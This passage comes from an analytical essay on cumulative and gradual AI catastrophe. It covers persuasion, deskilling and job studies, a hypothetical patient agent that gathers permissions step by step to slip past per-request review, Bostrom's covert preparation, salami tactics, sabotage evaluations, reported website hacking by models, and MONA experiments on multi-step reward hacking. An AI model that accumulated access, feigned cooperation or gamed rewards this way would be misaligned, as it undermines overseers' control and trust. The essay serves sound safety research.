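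So even the best-known scenario of accumulation ends in a decisive event, which makes it hard to tell how much the build-up contributes. A scenario with a smaller trigger, such as a regional blackout that a healthy society would repair within days, would make a stronger case for the hypothesis. The pathogens raise a similar problem, because a release would not need propaganda or unemployment to cause a catastrophe. Accounts of gradual disempowerment, in which people lose influence step by step as AI replaces them, do not depend on a decisive event.

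The scenario shows how the parts of the model could fit together, but gives no evidence of how likely this is. Several of its links are plausible separately. For example, a society with little trust would probably respond badly to a blackout. But as with the shared records, whether the damage would keep growing depends on how strong each link is, which Kasirzadeh does not estimate.

### Permanent collapse and the problem of prediction

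One of the two objections Kasirzadeh answers is that past civilisations have collapsed without causing human extinction or preventing recovery. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is far more interconnected than any past civilisation, so a failure in one region can quickly become global. Kasirzadeh's example is COVID-19, which spread from one region and disrupted economies and supply chains across the world.

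This reply explains how a collapse could spread but not why it would be permanent. COVID-19 is a mixed example, because global connections also helped scientists share the virus's genetic sequence and develop vaccines within a year. Past collapses left people elsewhere who could trade with the survivors or resettle the land. A worldwide collapse might not, which supports Kasirzadeh's position, but anyone arguing that the collapse would be permanent would still have to explain what would stop the survivors from rebuilding over several centuries. The objection is weaker under a lower standard of catastrophe, such as Bostrom's, which does not require permanent damage.

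The other objection is that the model is too complex to use, because nobody could track and predict the combined effect of so many small disruptions. Kasirzadeh treats the complexity as an advantage, because recognising how harms interact would help researchers choose what to monitor and look for early signs of instability. Computer simulations could test and refine the model.

Kasirzadeh is right that a complicated process can be real, and a simpler model that left out the main danger would be no use. But monitoring requires knowing which measurements matter and what level of each is dangerous. Kasirzadeh leaves critical thresholds to other work and acknowledges that researchers still have to model the feedback and check the models against data, so the reply is more a research plan than an answer. Without such models, almost any bad event or calm period could look like part of the build-up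 to collapse.

A more useful version of the hypothesis would make predictions that could fail. For example, researchers could measure each year how long a city takes to restore essential services without its AI systems. If the hypothesis is right, recovery should take longer as the city comes to depend more on those systems, even while everyday service improves. If recovery time stays the same for many years, the hypothesis would lose support, at least for those services.

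### How banks lost their resilience

Financial crises are the closest historical comparison. Kate Vredenburgh, a philosopher at the London School of Economics, uses them as the standard example of aggregative risk, her term for the kind of danger Kasirzadeh describes. Connected banks gradually become less able to absorb losses, nobody notices or corrects the weakness, and then a shock exposes it, without any single powerful bank manipulating the world economy into a crisis.

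In Vredenburgh's account, decades of deregulation led banks to hold less cash in reserve. The system still withstood shocks, because a bank that ran short could borrow from others. Those loans also hid the problem, because early shortages did not cause the failures that would have prompted stricter rules.

An example shows why this is dangerous. Suppose ten banks each cut their cash from $10 billion to $4 billion. If customers withdraw $10 billion from one bank, it borrows the missing $6 billion from the other nine and pays everyone. From outside, the system looks as safe as before. But if customers withdraw $10 billion from each of five banks at once, those banks need $50 billion, and the whole system holds only $40 billion. With the old reserves, all ten banks could have met withdrawals of that size at once.

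Reliance on AI could hide weakness in a similar way. When one hospital's AI system fails, the hospital can borrow staff from its neighbours, and patients may hardly notice. If all the hospitals depend on the same system and have cut the same jobs, they will all need extra staff on the day it fails and have none to lend. A long record of handling small failures well would be poor evidence that the hospitals could cope with a failure that hit all of them at once.

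Vredenburgh argues that a serious AI accident might, as some people hope, frighten governments into action before anything worse happens if the danger comes from a single powerful system. An accident is less likely to help where society absorbs every shock until it reaches a tipping point, because surviving the earlier shocks looks like proof of strength.

The comparison supports the claim that resilience can decline unnoticed, but it doesn't show that an AI-driven decline would end in permanent collapse. In 2008, governments and central banks stood outside the commercial banking system and could rescue it with public money. A society whose government, power supply and hospitals failed together might have no comparable rescuer. Banks also report their reserves in money, so regulators can add up the reserves and test whether the banks could survive a shock. Nobody has an equivalent figure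 for how well a country could manage without AI, and Vredenburgh says researchers still need to develop ways of measuring this kind of vulnerability.

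## What has been measured of slow harm from AI in use

Researchers have measured some effects of everyday AI use on people's opinions, judgement, skills and chances of finding work. Their results test the assumption that small effects add up, which every account of slow catastrophe relies on.

### Eight weeks of hidden persuasion

In May 2025, the chatbot Grok began bringing up a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa in conversations about baseball and sinus treatments. A company could steer its users less obviously by having a chatbot occasionally slip in an argument. If each argument had a small lasting effect, these effects might add up to a large change over months.

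Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested this with their own chatbot. Registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota first used it for four weeks to get accustomed to it. The researchers then randomly assigned 3,160 of them to three groups for eight weeks and paid them to hold at least ten conversations a week. In one group, the chatbot had hidden instructions to argue against each user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally. The other two groups used an ordinary chatbot, and one of them also had a single conversation at the end with a chatbot that argued openly against their view.

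Among the 2,566 people who completed the final survey, eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's answers vary). The one open conversation moved it by 0.36, about ten times as much. The covert argument shifted support for a payment of $1,500 a month by 1 percentage point, and the open conversation shifted it by 21 points. The 95 percent confidence interval for the covert argument's effect runs from −1.6 to 3.7 points, so the true shift in support may be zero.

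Seven weekly surveys showed no detectable effect in any week and no clear growth over time. If small influences simply added up, the covert group should have drifted further from the others each week.

One reason is that the chatbot rarely had a chance to bring up basic income. It did so in only about 3.4 percent of the covert group's conversations, and 40 percent of that group never saw a mention. Rarity does not explain everything, though, because people who had more persuasive conversations did not change their opinions more. The researchers used people's earlier conversations to predict who would give the chatbot the most chances. The top third later had an average of 1.87 persuasive conversations each, against 0.78 in the bottom third, but their opinions moved no further than those of the bottom third.

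A rough calculation shows that this is far from simple addition. Sentences about basic income totalled a median of 54 words in a covert conversation and 212 in the open one. People in the top third therefore received about 100 words, nearly half as many as in the open conversation. If persuasion were proportional to word count, their views would have shifted by about 0.17 standard deviations, five times the average effect in the covert group.

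Small influences may also fade before the next one arrives. The covert effect was 0.099 standard deviations among people who had given the chatbot an opening in the 24 hours before the survey, but 0.059 among those who had done so in the seven days before it. The researchers chose these groups afterwards, so the difference is only a hint. If half of each effect disappeared before the next mention, endless repetition would produce at most twice the effect of one mention. Longer discussions seem to have more lasting effects. In a separate test on the same platform, a slanted conversation about social media moved opinion by 0.168 standard deviations, and 0.101 remained three weeks later.

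The experiment tested light persuasion on one topic, so it does not show the effect of fifty mentions, several years of slanted answers on many topics, or a model trained to persuade rather than just instructed to. Velez and colleagues expect heavier persuasion to be easier to notice. Users found even the restrained chatbot slightly more biased than the ordinary one and were less willing to recommend it.

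The result also concerns how effects add up within one person, not across a population. If a chatbot used by a whole electorate of 150 million moved support by one percentage point, it would shift 1.5 million votes, which could decide a close election even though no voter had changed much.

Open persuasion is much stronger than a slight nudge. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) analysed 18,978 conversations and found AI more persuasive than world championship debaters and professional canvassers. It attributes the advantage to how quickly AI delivers large amounts of information, which a passing remark can't convey. But *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) finds no evidence of this effect outside studies. So far, studies have measured more danger from a few long conversations than from many slight nudges.

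### A tiny rate and a huge number of conversations

Chatbots can also distort a user's judgement without being told to persuade. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for this in 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. Sharma and McCain worked at Anthropic at the time, so the company was studying its own product.

In this study, a person is "situationally disempowered" to the extent that they hold false beliefs about reality, make value judgements that don't reflect their own values, or act against those values. A transcript rarely shows all of this, so the study mainly counts conversations that could cause it. One AI model filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and another rated the rest from "none" to "severe" on each of the three kinds of distortion. A conversation is rated mild if the chatbot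 fails to correct a wrong statistic, and severe if it confirms a user's delusion about a government plot.

Severe potential to distort beliefs appeared in 0.076 percent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Severe potential to distort value judgements or actions was rarer, but each appeared in more than one conversation in 10,000. Moderate cases were more common. Moderate and severe cases of any kind together made up about 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, about 5 percent of those about health, and less than 1 percent of those about software.

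The study also looked for signs that the distortion had actually happened, such as a user acting on a false belief or regretting a message the AI had written. It found signs of distorted beliefs in 0.048 percent of conversations and of distorted actions in 0.018 percent. Some users had ended relationships or lost money. Both rates are probably too low, because people who regret following a chatbot's advice may never return to the conversation to say so.

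Sharma and colleagues then multiply the rate by an assumed 100 million conversations a day:

100,000,000 × 0.00076 = 76,000 conversations a day with severe potential to distort beliefs

The same calculation for beliefs that the chatbot apparently did distort gives 48,000 conversations a day, or about 17.5 million a year. So a rate that looks negligible in a sample of transcripts can mean a great many cases.

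The total is much less certain than it looks. It applies Claude's rate to an imagined chatbot whose users might behave differently. It also counts conversations, not people. If each affected user had one such conversation a week, 17.5 million a year would involve about 340,000 people. Because severe conversations are rare, small rating errors could also change the total a lot. If the rating model wrongly marked one harmless conversation in 2,000 as severe, those mistakes would account for 50,000 of the 76,000. The study reports that over 95 percent of its ratings fell within one level of a human's, but that check is too coarse to rule out such an error rate.

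Even a large number of conversations in which a chatbot distorts someone's beliefs would not by itself be a catastrophe. At 17.5 million a year, there would be 175 million of them in ten years. For these to cause five million deaths, which would be a catastrophe by Chin's standard, one in 35 would have to lead to a death. Nothing in the study suggests a rate near that. The damage to society would have to come from how the distorted beliefs interact, for example by making a public emergency harder to manage, and a study of single conversations can't detect that.

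Sharma and colleagues argue that repeated distortions compound, because a person who acts on false beliefs ends up in situations that reflect those beliefs. Their evidence covers only what happens within a conversation. When a chatbot distorted a user's beliefs, the distortion usually grew as the conversation went on and the user built on each confirmation. Distortions of value judgements and actions mostly stayed at the same level.

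The trend over time comes from a different dataset, more than 500,000 conversations that users chose to rate between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with moderate or severe potential rose over that year, most sharply around June 2025. It rose even within the riskiest subjects, so a shift towards those subjects can't fully explain the increase. But the people who give ratings may have changed. For instance, if models make fewer simple mistakes, fewer users would complain about them, and emotional conversations would make up a larger share of those rated.

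Users rated these conversations more favorably than average, so a company that trained its models to earn approval might make them more distorting. The researchers tested one step in this process, using a model that scores answers during Claude's training. Choosing the answers it scored highest barely changed the rate of distorting answers.

### Doctors with and without AI

Loss of skill is easier to measure, because researchers can compare people's unaided work before and after they start using AI. The best-known example comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can become cancer. AI systems mark suspicious spots on the screen.

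A 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* compared 1,443 colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres performed without AI, some before the centres introduced AI and some afterwards. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4 to 22.4 percent, according to HMP Global Learning Network, a medical news publisher. The confidence interval for the fall runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

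The researchers did not assign AI at random, so other changes at the centres might explain part of the fall. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, made this point in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025). *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in diagnosis, classes the result as a "signal", meaning it suggests a hypothesis but does not establish it.

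A Norwegian trial has since found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They counted the examinations in which doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI removed |
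|---|---|---|---|
| 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The less experienced doctors found more polyps with AI, and neither group did significantly worse after losing AI than before having it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the two studies' results differ because the Polish doctors were still using AI in other examinations when they worked without it. On this view, doctors look less carefully while they are used to having help and recover once the help is gone.

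The trial is too small to be conclusive. For the experienced doctors, the margin of error includes a fall from 28 to about 23 percent, nearly as large as the fall in Poland. Some of the less experienced doctors did very few examinations in the last phase, and one did only 14. Of the 13 doctors, six got worse, five improved and two stayed the same.

### People who were never hired

The US economy has an estimated 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than expected from its growth between 2005 and 2019. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) takes this estimate from a November 2026 report by the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, and RAISE US, a nonprofit that, according to the Rockefeller Foundation, helps workers adapt to AI and is backed by large companies and philanthropies. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of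 the economy has added 4.4 million jobs.

The report attributes the gap to hiring. "The missing workers aren't being laid off," it says, but are never hired. If this is right, the change is hard to see as it happens, because a company that leaves a junior post empty dismisses nobody and so has no particular person to answer to.

The link to AI is weak. The best evidence is a fall in the share of job advertisements that are for entry-level posts. In industries that use AI widely, that share was 3 to 8 percent below its 2021–2026 average in the year to June 2026, while it barely changed in the economy as a whole. But the report behind these figures also gives higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom as possible causes. According to the Burning Glass Institute's *Rough time for office workers* (2026), core white-collar industries began losing jobs in late 2022. ChatGPT came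 out at the end of November 2022, so AI can hardly have started the decline.

The figure of 1.5 million also depends on the assumption that the old trend would have continued without AI. The gap is about 4.5 percent of the 33.4 million jobs that the trend predicts. Other causes would explain all of it if they lowered annual growth after 2019 by about two-thirds of a percentage point.

A survey of nearly 1,500 executives and senior recruiters found a different pattern, according to the Kentucky Chamber's *New Report Examines How AI Is Reshaping Entry-Level Hiring* (2026). Among employers that had at least explored AI, 46 percent said they had increased entry-level hiring in 2025, and 13 percent said they had reduced it. The survey relies on self-reports and counts employers rather than jobs, so deep cuts at a few large companies could outweigh small increases at many others.

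### Separate harms, a harmful total and permanent loss

Harm to many people does not necessarily weaken society. If chatbots mislead 340,000 people a year and each loses money or a friend, the harm is serious, but it may remain a set of separate personal losses. The conversations that Sharma and colleagues counted are evidence of this kind of harm.

Small harms matter to society when together they change something people share, such as an election result or the supply of trained staff. The missing junior jobs come closest to doing this, since a country that hires too few junior accountants or engineers will eventually run short of senior ones. That would be a harm from AI only if AI caused the drop in junior hiring, which the data can't yet establish.

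To show that a loss is permanent, researchers have to remove the cause and see whether people recover. In experiments with 3,996 Americans, reported in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (2026), Costello, Pelrine and colleagues instructed AI models to argue for a conspiracy theory. Participants' belief in the theory rose substantially, but later corrections reversed the effect. That is encouraging for single false beliefs that someone notices and corrects, though many of the misled users in the Claude study still believed what the chatbot had told them.

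The Norwegian trial also removed the AI, but all 13 doctors had done at least 100 colonoscopies before it began. Doctors who learn with AI from the start may have no earlier skill to recover. A review of five trials, *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Colonoscopy Improves Adenoma Detection by Trainee and Less-Experienced Endoscopists*, identifies their later performance without AI as the priority for future research.

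## How one patient agent could accumulate an advantage

An agent that patiently accumulates an advantage needs a plan, whereas chatbots can mislead some of their users and companies can hire fewer junior staff without anyone planning it. But someone who saw only one step of the agent's plan might be unable to tell it from these unplanned changes.

An agent that orders supplies for a group of hospitals might ask to see the staff rota, so that deliveries arrive when someone can unload them. Thousands of agents make requests like this, and most managers would agree. If the agent has no further aim, the request serves that week's deliveries and has little to do with next month's request. A patient agent would choose requests that support each other. The rota would help it deliver on time, punctual deliveries would earn it a higher spending limit, and the higher limit would let it rent computers.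 If a manager refused to share the rota, the agent would look for another way to reach its goal, whereas an unplanned build-up usually stops when someone removes its cause.

Choosing which permissions to request gives an agent a large advantage. Suppose a company has 1,000 permissions to give, and an agent would need five particular ones to control the company's servers. If managers hand out 100 at random, the chance that all five are among them is about one in 110,000. If the agent chooses its own requests, it needs only five approvals.

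### What the agent would gather

An agent that earns money can buy computing power to run more copies of itself, which can earn more money. With access to one system, it can often learn what other systems exist and who controls them. Managers who trust the agent after a year of good work may approve in a minute what they would once have examined for a day. If such gains let the agent's resources grow by 5 percent a month, they would double in about 14 months and grow 350-fold in ten years. Real growth would probably slow, partly because a large account attracts auditors who would ignore a small one.

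An agent could also try to influence the systems that replace it. IAI's *A rogue superintelligence could wait decades before striking* argues that a digital mind gains from patience because it doesn't age. But AI companies replace their models within months. If the company has a 5 percent chance each month of retiring or catching the agent, the agent has a 29 percent chance of lasting two years and a 0.2 percent chance of lasting ten. The agent therefore gains from waiting decades only if its successors share its goal. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report names eight ways a misaligned model could contribute to a catastrophe. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* explains that in two of them, the present model might corrupt the code or training data of later models.

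### Bostrom's covert preparation phase

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* describes a takeover in which patient accumulation leads up to a decisive act. Researchers create a system that can improve itself, and it does so until it far exceeds human ability. In the covert preparation phase that follows, it makes a long-term plan and gains resources and access to the outside world, while pretending to be cooperative and less capable than it is. Once it is strong enough not to need secrecy, it acts openly, perhaps beginning with a strike that leaves humans unable to resist.

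Like Yudkowsky, Bostrom expects a hostile system to behave well until it can win. That makes the hypothesis hard to test, since any record of good behaviour would be only weak evidence against it. In this story, the system also has extraordinary strategic skill before it begins to prepare. A less able agent would make mistakes while preparing, and each mistake would give its overseers a chance to notice what it was doing.

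### Schelling's salami tactics

Small steps can also succeed when everyone can see them. In *Salami Tactics* (2021), the political scientist Richard Maass traces the term "salami tactics" to Mátyás Rákosi, a Hungarian Communist leader of the 1940s. Rákosi claimed to have defeated rival parties by getting them to abandon ever larger parts of their membership, "like slices of salami".

In *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of *Arms and Influence* (1966), the economist Thomas Schelling illustrates the method with a child whose parents have said not to go in the water. The child sits on the bank with both feet in the water, then stands up, wades, and goes a little deeper. Soon the parents are calling to the child not to swim out of sight, though no single step clearly broke the rule.

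Schelling argued that every commitment has a threshold below which nobody enforces it, and that the threshold is usually unclear. No country would start a war because a few drunken soldiers had wandered across its border. An intruder can begin with something that small, call it an accident if anyone objects, and treat silence as permission to go further. The victim's main response is drastic, so no single step ever seems to justify it.

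An AI company could face the same problem. Say taking an agent out of service for a full investigation costs $1 million, and each new permission adds $50,000 to the damage the agent could do. A manager who weighs each request separately will never investigate, even after 100 requests have raised the possible damage to $5 million. Keeping a running total would have given the manager a reason to investigate at the 21st request, when the possible damage first exceeded the cost of an investigation.

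Salami tactics can fail. Schelling thinks the Soviet Union used them in Cuba for a long time without realising that American tolerance had a limit. He also argues that a country that can't enforce every detail of a commitment may benefit from a reputation for sometimes reacting when it need not, which he compares to booby traps placed at random. An AI company could similarly investigate a few harmless-looking steps thoroughly and without warning. An agent that splits its plan into many small steps gives overseers more chances to catch it. If the company investigated 1 percent of steps, and half of those investigations would expose a plan, an agent that took 500 steps would have only an 8 percent chance of escaping detection.

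Maass finds that salami tactics appeal to states when, among other conditions, retaliation would be costly and the victim is unlikely to reverse the gains. Neither condition currently holds for most AI agents, because a company can cancel a permission in minutes at little cost. Both would begin to hold if the company could no longer run its accounts or servers without the agent.

### Many copies, one agent

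A company may run 100,000 copies of a model at once, each in a separate conversation. The copies may be able to coordinate without exchanging messages, whereas human conspirators would need messages that someone might intercept. Because the copies have identical weights, they tend to make similar decisions in similar situations, and each can predict the others by working out what it would do in their place.

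Suppose a model slightly prefers software that gives AI systems more freedom. If each of its 100,000 copies advises one customer on a close choice between two products, and the preference tips 2 percent of those choices, 2,000 customers end up with the product that gives AI more freedom. One of Anthropic's eight pathways has this form, with a model doing safety research slightly worse than it could across many tasks. According to *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, Anthropic grants that this is hard to detect but considers it unlikely to cause a catastrophe by itself.

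Copies that don't communicate are poor at dividing up work. If a plan needs one copy to rent a server and another to pay for it, both might do the same half. Copies also receive different instructions, and those that each care only about their own task could become rivals. Copies can also share a preference without sharing a plan. The preference for freer software might be an accident of training that serves no goal, and any catastrophe it led to would then be unplanned aggregate harm.

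### Evidence on goals, continuity and long plans

Patient accumulation requires a goal that lasts. Older AI agents drifted easily from their assigned goals, and every agent in Arike and colleagues' *Technical Report* (2025) did so to some extent. Newer models drift less. In *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026), Menon, Saebo and colleagues told models to maximise a simulated fund's profits for 30 rounds, while using news and messages to press them to favour low emissions instead. The newer models kept to the goal almost perfectly. But when they took over from an older model that had already drifted, several continued in the same direction. Only GPT-5.1 consistently resisted drift across the experiments.

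These experiments show that a model can keep pursuing a goal it was given, not that it has one of its own. Menon and colleagues add that this persistence has a downside, because the inability to pursue a goal for long currently limits the danger from deceptive agents.

The evidence on models' own goals comes mostly from the companies that make them. In its pilot risk report on Claude Opus 4, Anthropic (2025) was moderately confident that the model had no consistent, coherent dangerous goals. According to a review by the AI evaluator METR (2026), the company's later report on Opus 4.6 extended a similar claim to any model it trained by its usual methods in the near future. By September 2026 Anthropic had raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing uncertainty after its models hacked real websites during cybersecurity tests. The hacking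 was serious misbehaviour, but by Anthropic's account the models were trying throughout to solve the exercises the testers had set. Each incident involved a single copy, which made no attempt to coordinate with other agents and gave no sign of a longer plan.

The agent also needs a way for one session to continue another's work. Even without memory, a new session might pick up a plan from the record of earlier work. AISI tested this by giving models a history in which sabotage was already under way. IST's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* reports that Claude Mythos Preview continued the sabotage at twice the rate of its predecessors, but did not start sabotage in tests without such a history. The testers supplied the history, so the result doesn't show that a model would leave one for later sessions. None of these studies shows a model using memory to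 carry a goal of its own from one session to the next.

Models are getting better at the long tasks that a long plan would require. *Summary and comments on Anthropic's pilot sabotage risk* records that one of Anthropic's main reassurances in 2025 was that Opus 4 was unreliable at complex tasks needing more than tens of minutes of independent work. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) reports that the model improved on its predecessor, Opus 4.8, in long-running knowledge work.

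Claw Times, a minor news site, describes a simulation in which a model built up leverage over a rival. In a competitive business game run by the evaluation firm Andon Labs, an early version of Mythos Preview turned a competitor into a dependent customer, then threatened to cut off its supplies. Because the goal of the game was to beat competitors, this shows some skill at accumulation but not a wish to accumulate power outside the game. None of these reports contains evidence of a model planning for months towards an aim of its own.

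Anthropic's August report relies mainly on the claim that its models are unlikely to be able to undermine oversight without leaving evidence. It argues that a harmful plan would take many attempts, that monitoring would cover many of them, and that staff would detect at least one. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, is sceptical because Anthropic did not notice unintended internet access in 141,006 test runs until it reviewed its records. A monitor that can't recognise a certain kind of behaviour is no more likely to catch the thousandth attempt than the first. This is also a problem for the 8 percent estimate above, which treats every investigation as a separate chance to find the plan.

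### MONA and the reward for long plans

Training could produce patient agents. In reinforcement learning, a model tries out actions, and training strengthens the ones that lead to reward. An early action gets credit for rewards that arrive much later, so a model can learn to prepare for something its overseers would not want. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, calls this multi-step reward hacking when at least two steps must combine to earn the reward. Its proposed remedy is "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", which removes the credit for later rewards.

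An ordinary agent learns to choose the action with the highest value of:

reward now + expected sum of later rewards

A MONA agent learns to maximise a different sum:

reward now + overseer's approval now

The overseer's approval is an estimate of how useful the action will be later. The agent can still learn long tasks, but only through steps whose value the overseer can see in advance. Training gives the agent no reward for preparing a bad plan, so the overseer doesn't need to detect one.

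The simplest of the three test environments, Camera Dropbox, is a small grid in which the agent should push one box into a hole. A camera ends the round when it detects a box going in, but an agent that blocks the camera can push in two. Each box earns 1 point and each step deducts 0.01. If the intended route took 5 steps and blocking the camera took 15, they would earn 0.95 and 1.85 points. The ordinary agent learned to block the camera. A MONA agent loses 0.01 points for blocking it and gains no approval, and it learned not to.

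The other two experiments used Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash. In one, the model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. Ordinary training taught it to write correct but trivial tests, followed by programs that passed them without solving the problem. With MONA, it scored lower on its own tests but did better on tests the researchers had kept back.

In the last environment, the model rewrote loan applications to leave out the applicant's nationality, then approved or rejected them using only the rewritten text. The researchers had designed the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer, while cash flow predicted it 70 percent of the time. After ordinary training, nationality still affected the decisions, although a monitor found no mention of it. After MONA training, nationality did not affect the decisions, and the model scored about as well as it could without using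 it.

An agent trained with MONA can't learn a good strategy if its overseer fails to see the point of it. One example is the move by DeepMind's AlphaGo that baffled experts during its match against the Go champion Lee Sedol. Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for the systems of 2025, whose failures could do only limited harm. The method also fails if approval depends on results. When the researchers let a frozen model finish each loan decision and used the outcome as the approval, nationality affected the decisions again.

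Later work is limited. A follow-up post, *MONA three month later*, reports that MONA can make an agent unlearn the trick of blocking the camera. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, confirmed from the original data that agents blocked the camera in 91.5 percent of cases after ordinary training and never after MONA training, which produced the intended behaviour 99.9 percent of the time. Heath then replaced the perfect overseer with one that had learned its judgements from examples. The best resulting agent never blocked the camera, but it did the task as intended only 11.9 percent of the time. Heath trained it for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, so it may have learned too little either to block the camera or to do the task.

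MONA therefore removes one source of patient plans, the rewards given in training, but not a goal that a model has acquired in some other way. An overseer who reviews each small permission separately could also still approve all of them.

### Telling a plan from drift

Overseers can't observe an agent's goal, so they would have to infer it from what the agent does. One sign of a plan is that the agent's work on unrelated tasks, such as payroll, deliveries and software, always ends with the agent having more access. Coincidence is an unlikely explanation for that pattern, but good performance can also produce it, because managers give more access to whichever system works best.

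Gains that are of little use separately but valuable together, like the five permissions that would give control of a company's servers, are stronger evidence of a plan. But hindsight can make a coincidence look deliberate. A list of 200 permissions contains about 2.5 billion sets of five, so a suspicious investigator will nearly always find one that looks like part of a sinister plan.

Overseers could also withdraw a permission and watch how the agent responds. An agent with a plan would look for a substitute, while an unplanned build-up should slow down. But an agent with a deadline will also look for another way to finish its work, and a patient planner might do nothing until the restriction ended.

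Finally, an agent might do its assigned task worse to gain an advantage, for instance by accepting late deliveries in exchange for access it doesn't need. Ordinary mistakes can look the same. A planner might also never show this sign, because many useful gains don't interfere with the task.

If plans are rare, even an agent that shows all four signs probably doesn't have one. Suppose that one agent in 1,000 has a plan, and that each sign is three times as common among agents with a plan as among those without. If the signs were independent, an agent that showed all four would have a 7.5 percent chance of having a plan. The real chance would probably be lower, because one innocent cause can produce several signs. For example, a company that favours one model will give it access everywhere and quickly make up for any refusal. A chance of a few percent doesn't establish that the agent is plotting,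 but it justifies withdrawing any permission that its task doesn't require.

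## How the two routes map onto sudden takeover and gradual disempowerment

Withdrawing a permission from an AI agent is easy only while people can still do its work themselves. They could lose that ability abruptly, if AI systems seized control, or over years, as AI replaced people in the economy, culture and the state. Researchers call the first threat model sudden takeover and the second gradual disempowerment. Neither definition specifies how many actions the loss takes, although it is natural to match sudden takeover with a decisive act and gradual disempowerment with cumulative harm.

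### Why institutions serve people

Economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well, but *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that nothing guarantees this. People steer these systems deliberately, for example by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. They also steer them without trying, because an economy needs workers and a government needs taxpayers, officials and soldiers. This unintended influence is easy to overlook because every society has had it. If AI removes the need for people's work, both kinds of influence weaken.

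In the United States, pay for work has made up about 60 percent of the economy for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70 percent. Companies make what people want because people can pay for it, and most people earn their money by working. Earlier machines took over particular tasks, such as weaving or arithmetic, and workers moved to others. AI may eventually do almost any mental work more cheaply than people, and a company that kept people in charge of its decisions would then lose business to one that didn't. People would also stop training for jobs they expected to disappear, which would leave employers more dependent on AI.

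Early signs could be misleading. In a simple model by Kulveit and colleagues, wages rise during the first years of automation and collapse before AI can do every task. Afterwards, people might still be rich, living on investments or government payments, but control a shrinking share of the world's resources. In a worse outcome, AI-run businesses would outbid them for land and energy until many could not afford necessities.

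Ideas have always needed people to spread them, so an idea that ruined the communities holding it tended to die out with them. That limit disappears if AI systems write, choose and pass on most of what people read and watch. An early example is Sydney, an erratic and sometimes hostile character that Microsoft's Bing chatbot adopted in 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, journalists wrote about it, and those texts became training data for later models. Kulveit and colleagues report that other companies' models fell into similar behaviour after a few lines of prompting. The character spread partly because models could easily reproduce it, though the harm was small.

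Governments that live on oil revenue instead of taxes tend to depend less on their citizens and answer to them less. A government that lived on taxes from AI companies might do the same. Soldiers and police can refuse to fire on a crowd, but a government with automated forces would not need their agreement. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) argues that in an arms race, commanders will conclude that AI should replace slower human operators, because refusing may look irresponsible.

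These systems might not correct each other. If the state taxed AI companies to support people who had lost their wages, those people would depend on a state that no longer needed them. Companies could also use their growing profits to influence laws and public opinion, as tobacco companies did for decades, and so weaken the voters and regulators who might have limited automation.

Gradual disempowerment doesn't require any AI system to seek power or disobey. Each system could do exactly what its owner asked while people as a whole lost influence. The harm would be unplanned and would come from the systems' combined effects. Sharma and colleagues suggest that the process could begin before AI works alone, if people who use AI assistants outcompete those who don't but produce work that reflects human values less well.

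The evidence for the argument is mostly historical analogy. Oil states support the claim that governments neglect people they don't need, but those governments still rely on human soldiers and officials, so they can't show what would happen if the need disappeared. It is also hard to establish that the loss of influence would be permanent. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that more automation would not be enough to make it permanent, because people must also lose every realistic means of regaining their influence. A country that ran its courts with AI but could still vote to bring back human judges would not meet that standard.

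### Christiano's slow and sudden failures

*What failure looks like* (Christiano, 2019) describes a similar slide with a different cause. Trial and error works well for goals that are easy to measure over short periods. A campaign can test which messages persuade people to vote for a candidate, but it can't test in the same way whether electing that candidate would bring about the society those people want.

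AI would make measurable goals much easier to pursue, so the gap between what institutions measure and what people want would matter more. A police force that used AI to reduce complaints might begin by preventing crime and end by hiding its failures and intimidating people who complained. For a while, people would correct such problems by choosing better measures. Eventually the systems would become too complex to correct without more AI, which would also pursue measurable targets. Reformers would struggle to decide what to change, since many people would be getting richer and people might never all agree that something had gone wrong.

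Christiano attributes the damage to bad targets, so in his account better ones would help. Kulveit and colleagues think people could lose influence even if every AI system met its target, because institutions would have less reason to choose targets that serve people.

The other half of *What failure looks like* describes a sudden breakdown. Training keeps the systems that score well, and a system that sought influence would also score well, because doing good work helps it gain influence. Like the hostile systems that Yudkowsky and Bostrom describe, it would behave well at first. If developers dealt promptly with small failures, they might never see a medium-sized one that would persuade governments to act.

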